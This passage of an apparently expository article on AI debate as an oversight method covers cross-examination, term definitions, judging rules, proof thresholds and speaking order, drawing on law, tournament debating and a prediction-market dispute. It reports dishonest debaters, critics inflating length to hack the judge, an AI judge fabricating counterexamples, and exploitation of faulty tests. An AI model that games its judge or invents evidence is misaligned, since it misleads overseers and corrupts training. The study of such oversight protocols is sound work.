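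Cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle harder problems. In the ledger debate, Alice could state each balance in full. If each line instead recorded the stock of a warehouse with a billion products, she could only summarise it, which would leave her free to change the details later. But Bob could ask a copy of Alice saved at the start how many units of product 40,312 there were after day 512. Because the copy has no access to the later debate, Alice is in effect bound to a complete inventory that nobody has written down. This extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially many steps.

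Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that questioning saved copies had made the method feel much more promising, and that this was one reason not to judge AI debate by the dismal record of political debate. People can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano proposed two substitutes for use in experiments with human debaters. In one, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers from the debater's notes. In the other, the debaters return to the point where the disputed term first appeared and replay the debate from there. Replaying requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

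### What cross-examination cannot fix

A copy of a debater can avoid committing to an answer, for instance by saying that a claim is badly framed and so neither true nor false. Barnes and Christiano replied that the debater couldn't use that claim later, because the opponent could quote the refusal. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. An opponent could also abuse the method by looking for a question so obscure that an honest debater's copies happen to answer it differently, then presenting the difference as a lie.

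Training may be a bigger difficulty. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent. Barnes and Christiano believe that the resulting game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge. The case for debate depends on an equilibrium in which debaters are honest, so cross-examination could weaken the argument that honesty wins even as it solves the problem of ambiguity. It also does nothing about obfuscated arguments, which can use every word consistently.

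Finally, a copy can explain what a debater meant but not what the person who asked the question meant. While building dishonest arguments for their physics problems, the researchers sometimes found that the problem was underspecified and that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable. They added a question-definer, who knows no more physics than the judge and answers questions about the wording without seeing the debate or the correct answer. The definer therefore can't deliberately favor one side, but if the original question didn't cover the case, the definer's answer adds to the question.

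### From "true" to "better"

Barnes and Christiano also changed the debate from whether a statement is true to which of two answers to a question is better. They did this because a statement's truth can be unclear, and they give the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so "true" is wrong and "false" suggests a king with hair. Under their rule, a debater can answer that France has no king, and the judge can prefer that answer without deciding whether the original sentence is false or meaningless. The rule also helps against imprecise claims, because an opponent can win by offering a more precise answer.

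Judging only which of two answers is better makes the verdict less informative, because the better answer may still be false. Judges also need a standard for "better", since one answer may be more precise and the other more useful to the person asking.

Comparing debaters' answers also causes problems when the answers are probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge checks what happened and prefers the answer that gave it the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Training on wins would therefore teach overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano fix this by training debaters on a score that penalizes confident mistakes. With the logarithmic score from the Pashkov debate, the honest debater averages about −0.14 and the dishonest one about −0.27, because the dishonest debater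 scores so badly in the 2% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

### Fixing the question in law and in competitive debating

Courts narrow a dispute before trial. In a civil case, the claimant sets out allegations in a written pleading, and the defendant admits or denies each one. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, when a response is required, any allegation the defendant doesn't deny counts as admitted, unless it concerns the amount of damages. The parties can also stipulate facts, which means agreeing that the court will treat them as established. Both bind a party before it knows how the argument will go. Cross-examination in AI debate is meant to do the same by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate.

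The parties to a dispute can agree on every fact and still disagree about what a word means. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a Swiss buyer had ordered "chicken" from a New York seller and received older birds fit only for stewing. The buyer said that the word meant young birds, and the seller said that it meant any chicken. The judge looked at the contract, the negotiations, trade usage, government regulations and market prices, and found support for both readings. The buyer lost because it had the burden of proving the narrower meaning, so the court could decide the case without settling what "chicken" really meant. The debate protocols of Barnes and Christiano have no direct equivalent of this rule.

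In competitive debating, the topic is called the motion, and in the British parliamentary format the first team to speak in favour defines it. If the motion is "This house would ban zoos", that team could make its case easier by defining a zoo as a roadside attraction that keeps animals in cages too small to turn round in. The rules long used at the World Universities Debating Championship therefore required a definition to have a link to the motion that a reasonable person would accept, and to leave the other side something to argue. Debaters call a definition that breaks the first requirement a squirrel, and one that breaks the second a truism. The first opposition speaker could challenge the definition and propose another.

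In American policy debate, the negative team can argue that the affirmative's plan falls outside the set topic, an argument known as topicality. A judge who agrees will normally vote for the negative, however good the plan is. This discourages tricks with definitions, but it also lets a negative team with no answer to the plan try to win by arguing about the meaning of a word in the topic.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

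Written rules did not prevent a well-documented dispute over the word "suit" in a 2025 market on Polymarket, an online platform where people bet on events by buying "Yes" or "No" shares. The bet was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, "Yes" would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. The images had to be authentic, and both taken and released within those dates. The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for settling the bet, but did not define a suit.

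The word "suit" was ambiguous from the start. When a reporter at the White House asked Zelensky that February why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. An earlier market, recorded in Struct's *Zelenskyy puts on a suit*, relied on publicly available pictures, but the new one relied on press reports. This left it unclear what to do if reporters called an outfit a suit and it didn't look like one.

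That happened on 24 June, when Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers he had already worn in Berlin in May. Several headlines called the outfit a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account did too.

Polymarket did not decide the matter itself. It used a system called UMA, which UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) describes. Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period. If they do, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes, weighted by the tokens each voter had staked:

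| Date of disputed proposal | Leading outcome | Share of votes | Share for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market settled as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trades. That total counts a share each time it changes hands, so it exceeds the amount the two sides stood to win or lose.

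The votes were very consistent, but they don't show that "No" was the right reading, because a 93% share of tokens isn't 93% of people and each vote after the first had a precedent to follow. Bettors had also contested earlier outcomes. Tim Craig reports in DL News that in March a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the US settled as "Yes", although the two countries had no official agreement. In The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, some users complain that large token holders can manipulate the system too easily, though the article offers no proof that anyone did so here. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders "thrashing it out in an online chatroom". Some of the criteria were also unwritten. Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* explains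 that Polymarket keeps its rules simple and that UMA's past rulings shape the outcomes, which newcomers often learn only after someone disputes their proposal.

In August 2025, UMA announced that Polymarket could restrict who proposes outcomes. The first list had 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone could still dispute a proposal, and token holders still made the final decision. UMA later lowered the entry requirement to five proposals. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month of the restriction. The restriction helps with careless or premature proposals, but it doesn't define ambiguous terms such as "suit" for voters.

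The other change was to the wording. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit and tie at the World Economic Forum* records a January 2026 market that required a "Western-style suit and tie" and listed a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie. The market's rules also linked to a picture of an outfit Zelensky had worn before, which they excluded as formal military attire. Showing an outfit that doesn't count is useful because it settles the case people had fought over.

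Agreeing on the definition of one term doesn't settle disputes over the next, though. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed over whether Polymarket's own US platform had gone "live" when only a small group of testers could use it. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that another market stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

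US regulators have also taken up the problem. According to Proskauer's *CFTC proposes new framework for event contracts*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's proposed factors for reviewing such bets include the phrase "clear, objective and publicly verifiable". The commission regulates Polymarket's US exchange. In ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026), executives describe that exchange as walled off from the international platform.

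### When the definition decides the dispute

A more precise definition of "suit" would have spared Polymarket's traders an argument, but it would also have determined the outcome. "No" would have won easily if the rules had required a necktie, as would "Yes" if they had accepted any matching jacket and trousers. This would have been fair to traders who knew the definition in advance, because they could have bet accordingly. But someone who wanted to know whether Zelensky had given up his wartime style of dress would have learned only whether he had met the definition.

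*Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), a US Supreme Court case, arose when a law school refused to recognise a religious student group that restricted its membership. The two sides stipulated that the school required recognised groups to accept any student, whatever the student's beliefs. The group later argued that the school's written policy was narrower and singled out groups like itself. The majority held the group to its stipulation and ruled, by five votes to four, that a rule requiring groups to accept everyone was constitutional. The dissenters objected that the Court had ruled on a different policy from the one the school had invoked when it turned the group down.

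An agreed definition is most likely to decide a debate in advance when the word being defined carries a judgment. Suppose two people disagree about whether a flat 20% income tax is fair. The tax is fair if they define a fair tax as one that takes the same share of everyone's income, and unfair if they define it as one that takes a larger share from the rich. Either way, the verdict follows from the definition. They disagreed about which definition to use, which is a choice between value standards.

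## What the judge is told to decide

Two sides can agree on what a question means without settling how the judge should decide between them. The judge could pick the answer that is probably true or the side that argued better. Debaters trained against that judge will learn to do whichever of these the judge rewards.

### The instructions in use

Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Without both requirements, a debater could win with a truism or a relevant falsehood, but the instruction doesn't specify how to weigh usefulness against truth. The judge also chooses a debater rather than an answer, and the debater who best meets this standard can still have the wrong answer. In the Pashkov debate, debater B's answer was wrong, but B accurately quoted the spy saying that his side favoured trouble near the United States,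 which was both true and useful.

*Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building AI judges, describes a debate judge that picks "the most convincing argument". This criterion does not mention truth, so a judge who finds an argument convincing but suspects a trick has no stated reason to vote against it. Debaters therefore gain from anything that convinces the judge.

In the New York University experiment, the judge instead stated a probability for each answer, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest confidence. The quality of the arguments mattered only as evidence about the story. The debaters could see the judge's probabilities after every turn, so they knew which arguments were working. A debater could also gain without winning, because each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. Raising that probability from 5% to 20% increased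 the score more than raising it from 80% to 95%. Michael and colleagues also let judges tell debaters what they needed to show, which rewards answering the judge's doubts directly. For example, one judge asked debater A to show that the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov.

In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judge labels one proposed answer right or wrong. The proposer can't win by showing that some other answer is worse, and the critic, who is free to agree, gains nothing by objecting to a correct answer. A program is correct if it meets the whole specification and passes hidden tests, and a logic puzzle answer is correct if its grid of coloured cells matches the solution exactly. To show that an answer is wrong, the critic therefore needs only one failing input or one wrong cell.

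Other instructions limit what counts as evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI debaters argue about stories the judge couldn't read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. Without this check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

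Khan and colleagues took debates on 150 questions and changed which side's quotations carried the "verified" mark. Under the first instructions, the AI judge's accuracy stayed about the same regardless of these changes. The researchers then explained the marks in more detail and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. The judge now followed this instruction even when doing so led to the wrong answer, so its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were unverified and low when the right side's were.

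Such a rule rewards debaters for finding good passages and copying them exactly. In a survey that 16 of the 21 human judges completed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Verifying a quotation can't show that it supports the conclusion. In a sample debate from Kenton and colleagues, two debaters disagreed about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both quoted the same sentence, which says that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that this made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same thing. The other argued that two ducts that join to form a third must be distinct from it. The judge still had to decide which inference was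 sound.

### Who has to prove it, and how strongly

Judging criteria also need to cover cases where the judge is unsure. The burden of proof determines which side loses in those cases, and the standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be to rule for the side that bears the burden.

The right standard depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C₁ be the cost of wrongly finding for the side with the burden, and C₂ the cost of wrongly finding against it. If the judge thinks that side is right with probability *p*, finding for it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C₁, and finding against it has an expected cost of *p* × C₂. The two are equal at

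p* = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂),

and the judge should find for the side with the burden only when *p* is above p*.

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is roughly the "balance of probabilities" in civil cases. If wrongly finding for the side with the burden of proof is nine times as bad as wrongly finding against it, the threshold is 0.9. A judge who is 70% confident in that side's case finds for it under the first threshold and against it under the second, even though the evidence and the judge's opinion of it are the same. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as saying that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

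In AI training too, the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. If the first mistake is four times as harmful, the judge should endorse an answer only when at least 80% sure of it. Yet in their main prompt for programming tasks, they told the judge to mark an answer wrong only after finding a concrete input on which it fails, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. That puts the burden of proof on the critic, although their own argument suggests putting it on the proposer.

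Unlike a court, a developer collecting training data can discard doubtful verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of this on verdicts from people who read finished debates. When they kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% remained, and 94% of those were right, compared with about 88% of all verdicts. But the discarded cases are presumably harder, so a model trained only on the rest would get less supervision on the cases where it needs more.

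Any such threshold depends on the judge being calibrated. If a judge is right only 80% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, those verdicts will pass a threshold of 0.9 even though one in five is wrong.

### A rule chosen to minimise mistakes

A judge could weigh each argument as it comes, or commit in advance to a rule about which replies defeat which arguments. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein work out which rule produces the fewest wrong verdicts in a very small debate.

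Five facts bear on a decision. Each favours side 1 or side 2 with equal probability, which makes 32 equally likely cases, and the side with more facts in its favour should win. Both debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each can reveal only facts that favour their own side. The judge has time to hear only two facts. If each debater may present one, a judge who counts them will nearly always see a tie.

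Suppose first that only side 1 speaks and must present two facts in its favour. If the judge accepts any two, side 1 wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two facts favour it. The judge can do better by dividing the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring both facts to come from the same group. Any three facts include two from one group, so side 1 still wins whenever it should. It wins wrongly in only four cases, when the only facts in its favour are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

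Now suppose side 1 presents one fact and side 2 replies with another. The best rule accepts only certain replies:

| Side 1 opens with | Side 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If facts 1, 2 and 3 favour side 1, it can open with fact 1. Only fact 2 would defeat that, and side 2 can't use it, so side 1 rightly wins. The rule fails in three cases. Side 1 wins wrongly when only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour it, and it loses wrongly when exactly facts 1, 3 and 5 do. The totals compare as follows:

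| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One side presents any two facts | 10 |
| One side presents two facts, best rule | 4 |
| Both sides present one fact at the same time, best rule | 5 on average |
| One side presents a fact and the other replies, best rule | 3 |

The order of the arguments matters under the best rule. Side 1 wins if it opens with fact 1 and side 2 replies with fact 3, and also if it opens with fact 3 and side 2 replies with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has some pair of facts where neither defeats the other as a reply. A judge who followed such a rule would look inconsistent to anyone who expected equal facts to count equally.

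The rule works because a reply also reveals which facts the debater could not cite. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* shows that the judge has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the arguments. If side 2 answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can infer that fact 2, which would have won, favours side 1. Side 1 then has two known facts to side 2's one, and it has the majority in three of the four possible combinations of the remaining two facts.

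People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to imagine a debate about education in capital cities around the world, and how they would answer evidence that it had got worse in Amsterdam. The students could cite improvement in only one of four other cities, and 78% chose Brussels, the nearest. Distance has no bearing on the question, but citing a distant city such as Cairo might suggest that education had got worse in Brussels too.

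But the best rule is hard to put into words. Suppose the five facts are about Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, and the judge can only use a rule stated in terms of "Far East" and "not Far East". The best such rule for an exchange requires side 2 to answer a city with another from the same group, and it makes seven mistakes. With the same two terms, a judge who hears only one side and asks for two cities from the same group makes four mistakes. So adding an opponent can make verdicts worse when the rule has to be simple enough to state.

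The result depends on what debaters are allowed to say. As with the ten-part machine, the difficulty disappears if one debater can make a general claim that the other can try to refute. If side 1 can claim that three particular facts favour it, and side 2 wins if it shows that one of them doesn't, the judge makes no mistakes and hears only one piece of evidence.

### Whether people follow their instructions

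A rule can reduce mistakes only if the judge understands and applies it. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested this with mock jurors, who hear or read a case and then give a verdict.

Standard jury instructions are hard to understand. In *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Charrow and Charrow played 14 standard California instructions for civil cases to 35 people called for jury service in Maryland and asked them to explain each one in their own words. Even with lenient marking, the explanations covered only a little over half of the content. Rewriting the instructions in plainer language helped, but other research suggests it doesn't solve the problem. In *Jury Instructions: A Persistent Failure to Communicate* (1988), Steele and Thornburg found that jurors correctly paraphrased about 13% of the standard instructions they tested and about 25% of a rewritten version. Paraphrasing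 is a demanding test, since someone may be able to apply a rule they can't restate.

Understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee obedience either. Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, gave 81 mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. Some versions included a wiretap recording that incriminated the defendant:

| What jurors learned about the recording | Voted guilty |
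|---|---|
| No recording in the case | 24% |
| The judge allowed it | 79% |
| The judge told them to ignore it because the police obtained it illegally | 55% |
| The judge told them to ignore it because it was hard to make out | 24% |

The jurors ignored the recording when they had reason to think it unreliable. When the only objection was to how the police had obtained it, many used it anyway, perhaps because it still seemed to show what had happened. Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but later work supports the pattern. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that evidence jurors were told to ignore still tended to affect their verdicts, and that giving a reason for excluding it could improve compliance.

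Numbers can make a standard of proof clearer. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors in civil cases one of three standards: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Among jurors who read the usual legal definitions, stricter standards did not reduce verdicts for the claimant as intended. Among those told they had to be 51%, 71% or 91% sure, the claimant won less often as the standard rose. This does not show that jurors who felt 91% sure were right 91% of the time.

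Mock jurors often read only a short summary and know that nobody will go to prison, so these effects may be larger or smaller in real trials. For a debate protocol with human judges, the results support using plain wording and a numerical threshold, and giving a reason for any rule that excludes evidence.

### Tournament judges and AI models that score speeches

At the World Universities Debating Championship, judges rank four teams by how well they would persuade an open-minded, well-informed voter, and also score each speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that formal competitions tell judges to set aside their expertise on the topic and rely on the evidence presented. This keeps the result from depending on who the judge is. But a false claim may then stand if the other side fails to challenge it, even if the judge knows it is false.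 A protocol meant to find the truth should have the judge use that knowledge.

Agreement between tournament judges is hard to interpret. Panels at the World Championship discuss a debate and try to reach a consensus, so the final ranking doesn't show how much the judges differed at first. Judges in American policy debate usually vote separately, which shows the split, but the rate of unanimous decisions still has to be compared with a benchmark. Three judges who tossed coins would all agree in 25% of two-sided debates, and three who each independently picked the better team 80% of the time would all agree in only 52%.

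*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judges on a simpler task. It used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, 152 given by human experts and the rest produced by computer systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". The researchers asked 23 AI models to do the same.

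The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of human raters averaged below 0.5, even with a single criterion and a five-point scale. Some AI models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B did better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. But size wasn't the only factor, since OpenAI's o3 matched the average human ratings less well than some other advanced models did.

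The stronger models mostly ranked the speeches as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, as people did, but it gave speeches generated by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. People and this model might therefore reach similar verdicts if they only had to choose the better speech, but they would disagree about which speeches pass if the pass mark were 3, even though both had the same written criterion.

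The study measures agreement about speech quality, and a good speech can support a false claim. Each judge also saw one speech at a time, without an opponent's reply, so the results give little evidence of how well these models weigh two sides.

### What happens when an AI judge gets a longer rubric

More detailed criteria might be expected to help an AI judge, which can at least read them all each time. Elasky and colleagues tested this by removing instructions. Their main prompt had four clauses that told the judge to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to require a concrete failing input before marking a program wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They ran the judges again on the same programming debates without these clauses. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers:

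| Judge | Protocol | Full prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The extra clauses hurt the smaller Qwen judge when it heard only one side. Elasky and colleagues had noticed that this judge sometimes made up failing inputs, often through arithmetic errors, and used them to overrule two debaters who both said, correctly, that a program worked. The judge offered these inputs to meet the prompt's requirement for a counterexample, which was meant to prevent careless rejections.

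gpt-oss-20B did worse with the shorter prompt, partly because the share of its debate verdicts in a readable format fell from over 99% to 87%. The removed clauses had apparently helped it format its answers. A rubric that works for one judge may therefore fail with another for reasons that have little to do with the rubric's content.

The prompt also changed how useful debate appeared to be. With the smaller Qwen judge, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points under the full prompt and 7.3 under the shorter one. Debate's score hardly changed, so about half of its apparent advantage came from instructions in the full prompt that had lowered consultancy's score. With the larger Qwen judge and the shorter prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

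Other additions to the judge's instructions have done little. Kenton and colleagues tried giving judges six worked examples and, separately, having them reason step by step before answering. Neither helped consistently, and the reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Sternlicht and colleagues found that when models were asked for reasons, most of the larger ones agreed slightly more with people, but some smaller ones did worse.

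Rubrics written for a particular question look more promising. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and an AI judge marks whether a reply meets each criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. On a sample that physicians also marked, the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But writing such a rubric requires someone who knows what a good answer contains, and debate is meant for questions where nobody available does, so a debate judge would usually have to work from general criteria.

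### When the criteria miss what matters

Fixed criteria make verdicts comparable. If one judge rewards the truer answer and another the better speech, we can't learn anything about the debates by comparing their verdicts. Publishing the criteria also lets both sides prepare and lets outsiders check the verdict. Liu and colleagues propose recording each judge's reasons along with the verdict, ideally with reference to a rubric, so researchers can study how judges decide.

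The criteria can still differ from the standard that researchers use to score the judge. This happened with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. In earlier experiments, judges who read a debate endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge rightly approved them, so the test marked the debaters and the judge wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the tasks, or 57%.

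Debaters can exploit faults like this. If the judge's criterion is whether a program passes the test, a critic can win by truthfully saying that a sound program will fail it. A proposer can defend the same program by pointing to the specification. Elasky and colleagues repaired 768 tasks and removed four that they couldn't make unambiguous without changing the problem.

Criteria can also cover too little. In trial debates about mathematics, the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. In one debate, the proposer reached the right number using a crucial claim that the critic accepted without properly checking. A verdict of "correct" was accurate, but training on it would also have rewarded the unchecked step. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason and suggest grading the reasoning against a rubric instead.

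It is less clear how much debaters gain from knowing the criteria. When Khan and colleagues told AI debaters how the judge would score them, Claude 2.1 became slightly more persuasive and GPT-4-Turbo did not. Neither model had trained on the judge's verdicts. A debater trained on those verdicts could learn what the judge rewards without seeing the written criteria, so keeping the criteria secret would offer little protection. Secrecy would also leave an honest debater guessing at what to prove.

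## Speaking order, length limits and stopping rules

Even under clear judging criteria, a debater can gain by speaking last, writing more, or ending the debate at a favorable moment. These advantages don't depend on being right, so the protocol has to specify the speaking order, length limits and stopping rule before the debate starts.

### Who gets to answer whom

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's argument at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, one side writes first, and the other reads its argument before replying. Over three rounds, simultaneous debaters can each answer two of their opponent's arguments, because nobody can reply to the last round. In a sequential debate, the first speaker can answer only two, but the second can answer all three.

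The New York University debates combined the two formats, with simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. Michael and colleagues withheld each pair of speeches from the judge until both were ready, because debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which side was wrong.

Simultaneous turns don't remove every effect of order, because the judge still has to read one side first. A judge who always picks the first side would score 100% if the correct side always came first. Showing this judge each debate in both orders brings the score down to 50%, the same as guessing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used both orders with all their AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order was swapped, while remaining more than 98% confident. Human judges showed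 little bias of this kind.

Experimenters can swap the sides in a simultaneous debate by rearranging the same arguments, but a sequential debate has to be run again because the second speaker's arguments reply to the first speaker's. To find out which of two debaters is more persuasive, experimenters also have each one defend both answers, since one answer may be easier to defend.

Judging each debate twice, once with the answers in each order, doubles the work. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that it made no significant difference to average accuracy, even though their AI judges often favoured the answer in one position, and concluded that randomising the order is enough. Random order works for an average over many debates, but it doesn't help someone with a single dispute that the order might decide. Judging that dispute in both orders would at least show whether the verdict depends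 on the order.

### Does it help to speak first or last?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested sequential debate on 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. Four AI models debated in every pairing, and a weaker model judged. Each side took three turns of about 200 words. Each pairing held 290 debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half. The exception matched the strongest debater with the weakest, and that gap in ability may have outweighed any effect of speaking order.

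Order may not be the only cause. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of a judge who disagreed with it, then chose its side. Models often switched to that judge's side, although the actual judge had instructions to stay objective. The model that chose probably also spoke first. If so, first speakers were often arguing against their own earlier views, and Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they did that.

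An experiment with human judges suggests the opposite. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. Each side gave three speeches, with the same side going first in every round. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won more often in both cases. In most of the debates, one side also used a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon. Participants chose that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

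However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed. The side accusing the culprit opened in two, and the side accusing an innocent suspect opened in the other two. If the evidence in the second pair was more misleading, accuracy would have differed in the same way even if speaking order had no effect. Recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only two stories for each speaking order.

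Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debate when AI judges decided questions with known answers. Speaking second could still be an advantage, because its effect on accuracy could cancel out if the correct side spoke second half the time. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time if order had no effect, and speaking second adds ten percentage points to a side's chance of winning. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first, which still averages 70%.

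Speaking order may favor the first or the last speaker depending on the judge and the questions, so protocol designers can't safely correct for it by giving one side a fixed handicap. They would have to measure the effect with their own judges or use both orders.

### How much each side may write

AI judges tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments won more often. So in their main experiments, they asked for about 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Longer arguments may help human judges, though. Of the 16 who answered the survey, 56% said longer arguments made a debate easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

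Training makes the problem worse, because a debater can learn to write more. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer solved mathematics problems and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, the proposer can't learn from the result.

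Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess, with no limit on the proposer's solution. At 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held steady. The limit can make critiques less clear, because a subtle mistake in a long solution can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will produce judge hacking unless some rule restricts the players, and they would like to find a less crude rule than a word limit.

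Limits can also keep an experiment valid. In the New York University debates, the limit on quotations let the two sides together reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. With unlimited time and quotations, they could have shown the judge the whole story, and the experiment would no longer have tested whether debate helps someone who hasn't read it.

### Three ways to end a debate

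Most of these experiments fixed the number of rounds, which makes debates easy to compare and gives neither side control over when they end. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that let debaters criticise their opponent in the second and defend themselves in the third. But debaters who know which round is last also know that nobody will answer what they write in it.

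Michael and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the length open, so that debaters always have to expect a reply. They suggest this may help explain why their debates improved judges' accuracy when earlier experiments with one or two turns had not. Those experiments also differed in other ways, including that their judges had 90 seconds to look through the story themselves.

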